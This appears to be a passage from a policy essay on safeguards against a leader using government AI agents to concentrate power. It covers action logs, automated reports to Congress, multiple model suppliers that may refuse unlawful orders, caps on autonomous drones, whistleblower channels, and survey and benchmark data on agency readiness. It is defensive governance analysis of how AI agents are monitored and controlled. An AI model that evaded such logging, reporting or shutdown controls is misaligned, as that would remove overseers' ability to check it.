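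Detailed logs also have a serious drawback, because a leader could read them too. A record of every question staff ask would show who had looked up the rules on whistleblowing or questioned an order, making it much easier to supervise officials in the way Rozenshtein describes. To keep a leader from using the logs this way, the law would have to restrict who can search them and require a record of each search.

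A president could weaken the system by telling agencies to treat less material as records or by declining to enforce the rules. A legal duty to keep records protects the public only if a court is willing and able to enforce it. American Oversight's *Trump administration endangering national security with records law stance* (2026) reports that former National Archives officials have asked an appeals court to reject the administration's position in a dispute over the long-standing duty to keep presidential records. American Oversight is a campaigning group that opposes the administration on this issue.

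### Automatic reports and help for the other branches

Someone outside the executive has to read the logs. Forethought suggests that software could automatically flag suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or to a court like the one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The Lawfare scholars ask whether government AI could blow the whistle to Congress, or send designated committees updates in real time. Such reports would be the closest substitute for leaks by officials, and they would not require anyone to have the courage to come forward.

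The volume of reports would be a problem. If an agency's agents take 10 million actions a day and software flags one in 10,000, a committee receives 1,000 reports a day. Twenty staff who each read ten a day would read 200. The committee would need its own AI to sort the rest, as well as a fairly narrow definition of what to flag. It might ask only for reports of refused orders, searches for politicians or journalists, and changes to a model's standing instructions.

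A committee chair from the president's party may also ignore a damaging report, so copies should go to the senior member of the other party too. A president would probably argue that software inside the executive branch cannot send secrets to Congress against his will. But the committee would notice if he turned the reports off, whereas nobody notices when an official is too frightened to report.

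Congress and the courts also need to work faster. Forethought recommends training, technical fellowships and AI tools for lawmakers and judges, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine AI in national security. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. AI could help a tribunal handle the many appeals that automated decisions may cause, or help Congress draft a precise rule before a new practice becomes routine.

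These tools would be less useful if a tribunal relied on a ministry's model and data, because it might then agree with nearly all of the ministry's mistakes. Judges would therefore need a different model, preferably under a contract that the executive does not manage, and they would still have to read the difficult cases themselves.

A president would find it hard to take such tools away from Congress and the courts, because they run their own offices. He could still veto their funding or pressure their suppliers. The larger weakness is that better tools cannot make a legislature want to oversee its leader. The Dutch parliament discovered without AI that families were losing their homes and savings.

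### More suppliers and more commanders

Using several suppliers protects a government from depending on one company. This matters because contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed US systems for which agencies reported who developed them, according to Brookings. OMB recommends, but does not require, that agencies prefer products that work with other suppliers' products and consider contract terms that prevent lock-in.

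Using several suppliers can also restrain a leader, depending on how an agency arranges their models. Suppose three models each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If the leader needs only one to comply, there is a less than 1% chance that all three will refuse. If all three must approve the order, there is a 49% chance that at least one will stop it. The real chance would be lower than 49%, since companies train their models on similar data and the models tend to make similar judgements. Requiring all three to approve would also be expensive and would often delay lawful work, so an agency could reserve it for rare and serious actions, such as cutting off a whole group's benefits.

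A leader who controls purchasing could go back to buying from one obliging supplier. An outside body could make this harder by choosing at least one of the three models.

Limits on military AI address the danger of a coup more directly. Forethought suggests capping how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and designing weapons that will not work in certain places. Suppose seizing a capital takes 10,000 armed drones. If one general can command them all, the plotters need only that general. With a cap of 500 drones per person they need 20 commanders, and with a cap of 100 they need 100. If each commander has a 2% chance of refusing or disclosing the plan, the chance that at least one does so rises from 2% with one commander to 33% with 20 and 87% with 100.

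This is the only proposal here that directly reverses the concentration of power, because it raises the number of people who have to cooperate. It could also hamper a commander in war, who may need thousands of drones at once and have no time to consult. A cap that applied only within the country's borders would avoid most of this problem. The drones would have to detect their location, and plotters might try to fake the signal used for that.

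The United States now limits autonomous weapons mainly through a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time, as Forethought notes. A law would be harder to remove, but it would still need to bind the president. American missile crews have long needed two officers to launch a nuclear weapon, but that rule doesn't bind the president, who can order a launch alone.

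### Protecting the people who remain

As staff numbers fall, each person who can disclose an abuse becomes more important. Technicians who maintain the models will often be the only people to see an improper instruction, and many will work for contractors. Forethought wants clearer rights for national security staff to speak to Congress. The Lawfare scholars ask whether AI tools could help these staff report anonymously to inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies. Anonymity is harder to promise when few people could have known about the abuse.

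The executive can block such reports even when the law protects the person who makes them. In 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that the law did not require the acting director of national intelligence to send it to Congress, and he withheld it until after the dispute became public.

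A president can also remove the people who receive complaints. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A judge later found that he had broken a law requiring notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them. Letting whistleblowers report directly to both parties in Congress would therefore protect their messages better than adding another office inside the executive branch.

### How ready agencies are

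The best available survey of how US agencies oversee AI agents is Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026). It covers more than 200 federal technology executives, who answered in March, according to Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026). About 77% called oversight frameworks essential, but far fewer had the main parts of one:

| Safeguard | Share reporting it |
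|---|---|
| Logs of all AI actions | 89% |
| A person in the loop for critical functions | 79% |
| Liability or responsibility clauses for AI suppliers | 44% |
| A documented procedure for shutting an agent down | 29% |
| A policy on testing before use | 20% |
| A framework for responding to incidents | 8% |
| A framework for overseeing suppliers | 6% |

The high figures probably reflect intentions, since only 15% of respondents said their agencies had fully or partly implemented AI agents. Most of the 89% who require logs therefore have little to log yet. ServiceNow, a software company, paid for the survey, and its conclusion is that agencies need the kind of central control system the company sells.

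Other surveys suggest that officials overestimate their readiness. According to MeriTalk, 94% of federal IT leaders considered their organisations prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined rules for human review or for referring problems upwards. In the Market Connections survey, 84% claimed to have documented policies for referring problems upwards. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the surveys defined these policies differently. ExecutiveBiz's *Federal Agencies Deploy Agentic AI Faster Than They Can Secure It* reports that in a third survey, by the contractor Booz Allen, 22% had not settled who is accountable when an agent causes a security incident.

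Agencies also lack good tests to use before they buy. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems. They looked for a benchmark that tests a whole process of connected tasks, uses realistic work, covers jobs specific to government, and reports both cost and fairness between groups, but found none that did all of this. Only eight tested connected processes specific to the public sector. Only 1.9% of papers reported fairness, and only one reported both fairness and cost.

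A language model did most of the sorting, and the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand to check it. They argue that the model is unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark because it was generally more lenient than they were. It was more lenient about realism and connected tasks, but stricter about what counted as public-sector work, accepting 15% of the checked papers while the researchers accepted 24%. It may therefore have missed a few relevant benchmarks. The shortage is still clear, because so few papers reported fairness at all.

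A benchmark that met all of these criteria could still miss the danger of concentrated power. Rystrøm and colleagues ask whether an agent does government work well, cheaply and fairly, but not whether it would refuse a minister's unlawful order, record it or report it. An agency that wanted law-following AI would need tests with realistic case files, a superior who claims legal authority and a lawyer's memo approving something plainly illegal.

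### The cost of going slowly

Safeguards can delay useful work. If a tool would save 60 days on each disability claim and an office handles 200,000 claims a month, a three-month assessment adds a total of 36 million days to claimants' waits. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has found that agencies and suppliers struggle to work out how the growing guidance on AI fits with older purchasing rules, including when they should do an assessment. Small agencies, which have few specialists, are likely to find this hardest.

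This is a strong argument for simpler paperwork. OMB already exempts small, time-limited pilots from its main requirements on certain conditions, so an agency can try out a claims tool before assessing it fully. But the argument gives little reason to oppose most of the safeguards described above, which would barely slow down a claims office. Logging is automatic, a cap on armed drones doesn't affect pensions, and a model can refuse to help rig an election and still process injury claims.

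Fear of AI can also slow its adoption. Brookings suggests that officials may be more reluctant to use AI because the administration explicitly linked it to job cuts through DOGE. It also lists low public trust as an obstacle. Officials and the public would have less to fear if an agency kept enough experienced staff to check the software and run the service without it. But the agency would save less money, and a finance ministry may want to cut those staff first once the system works well.
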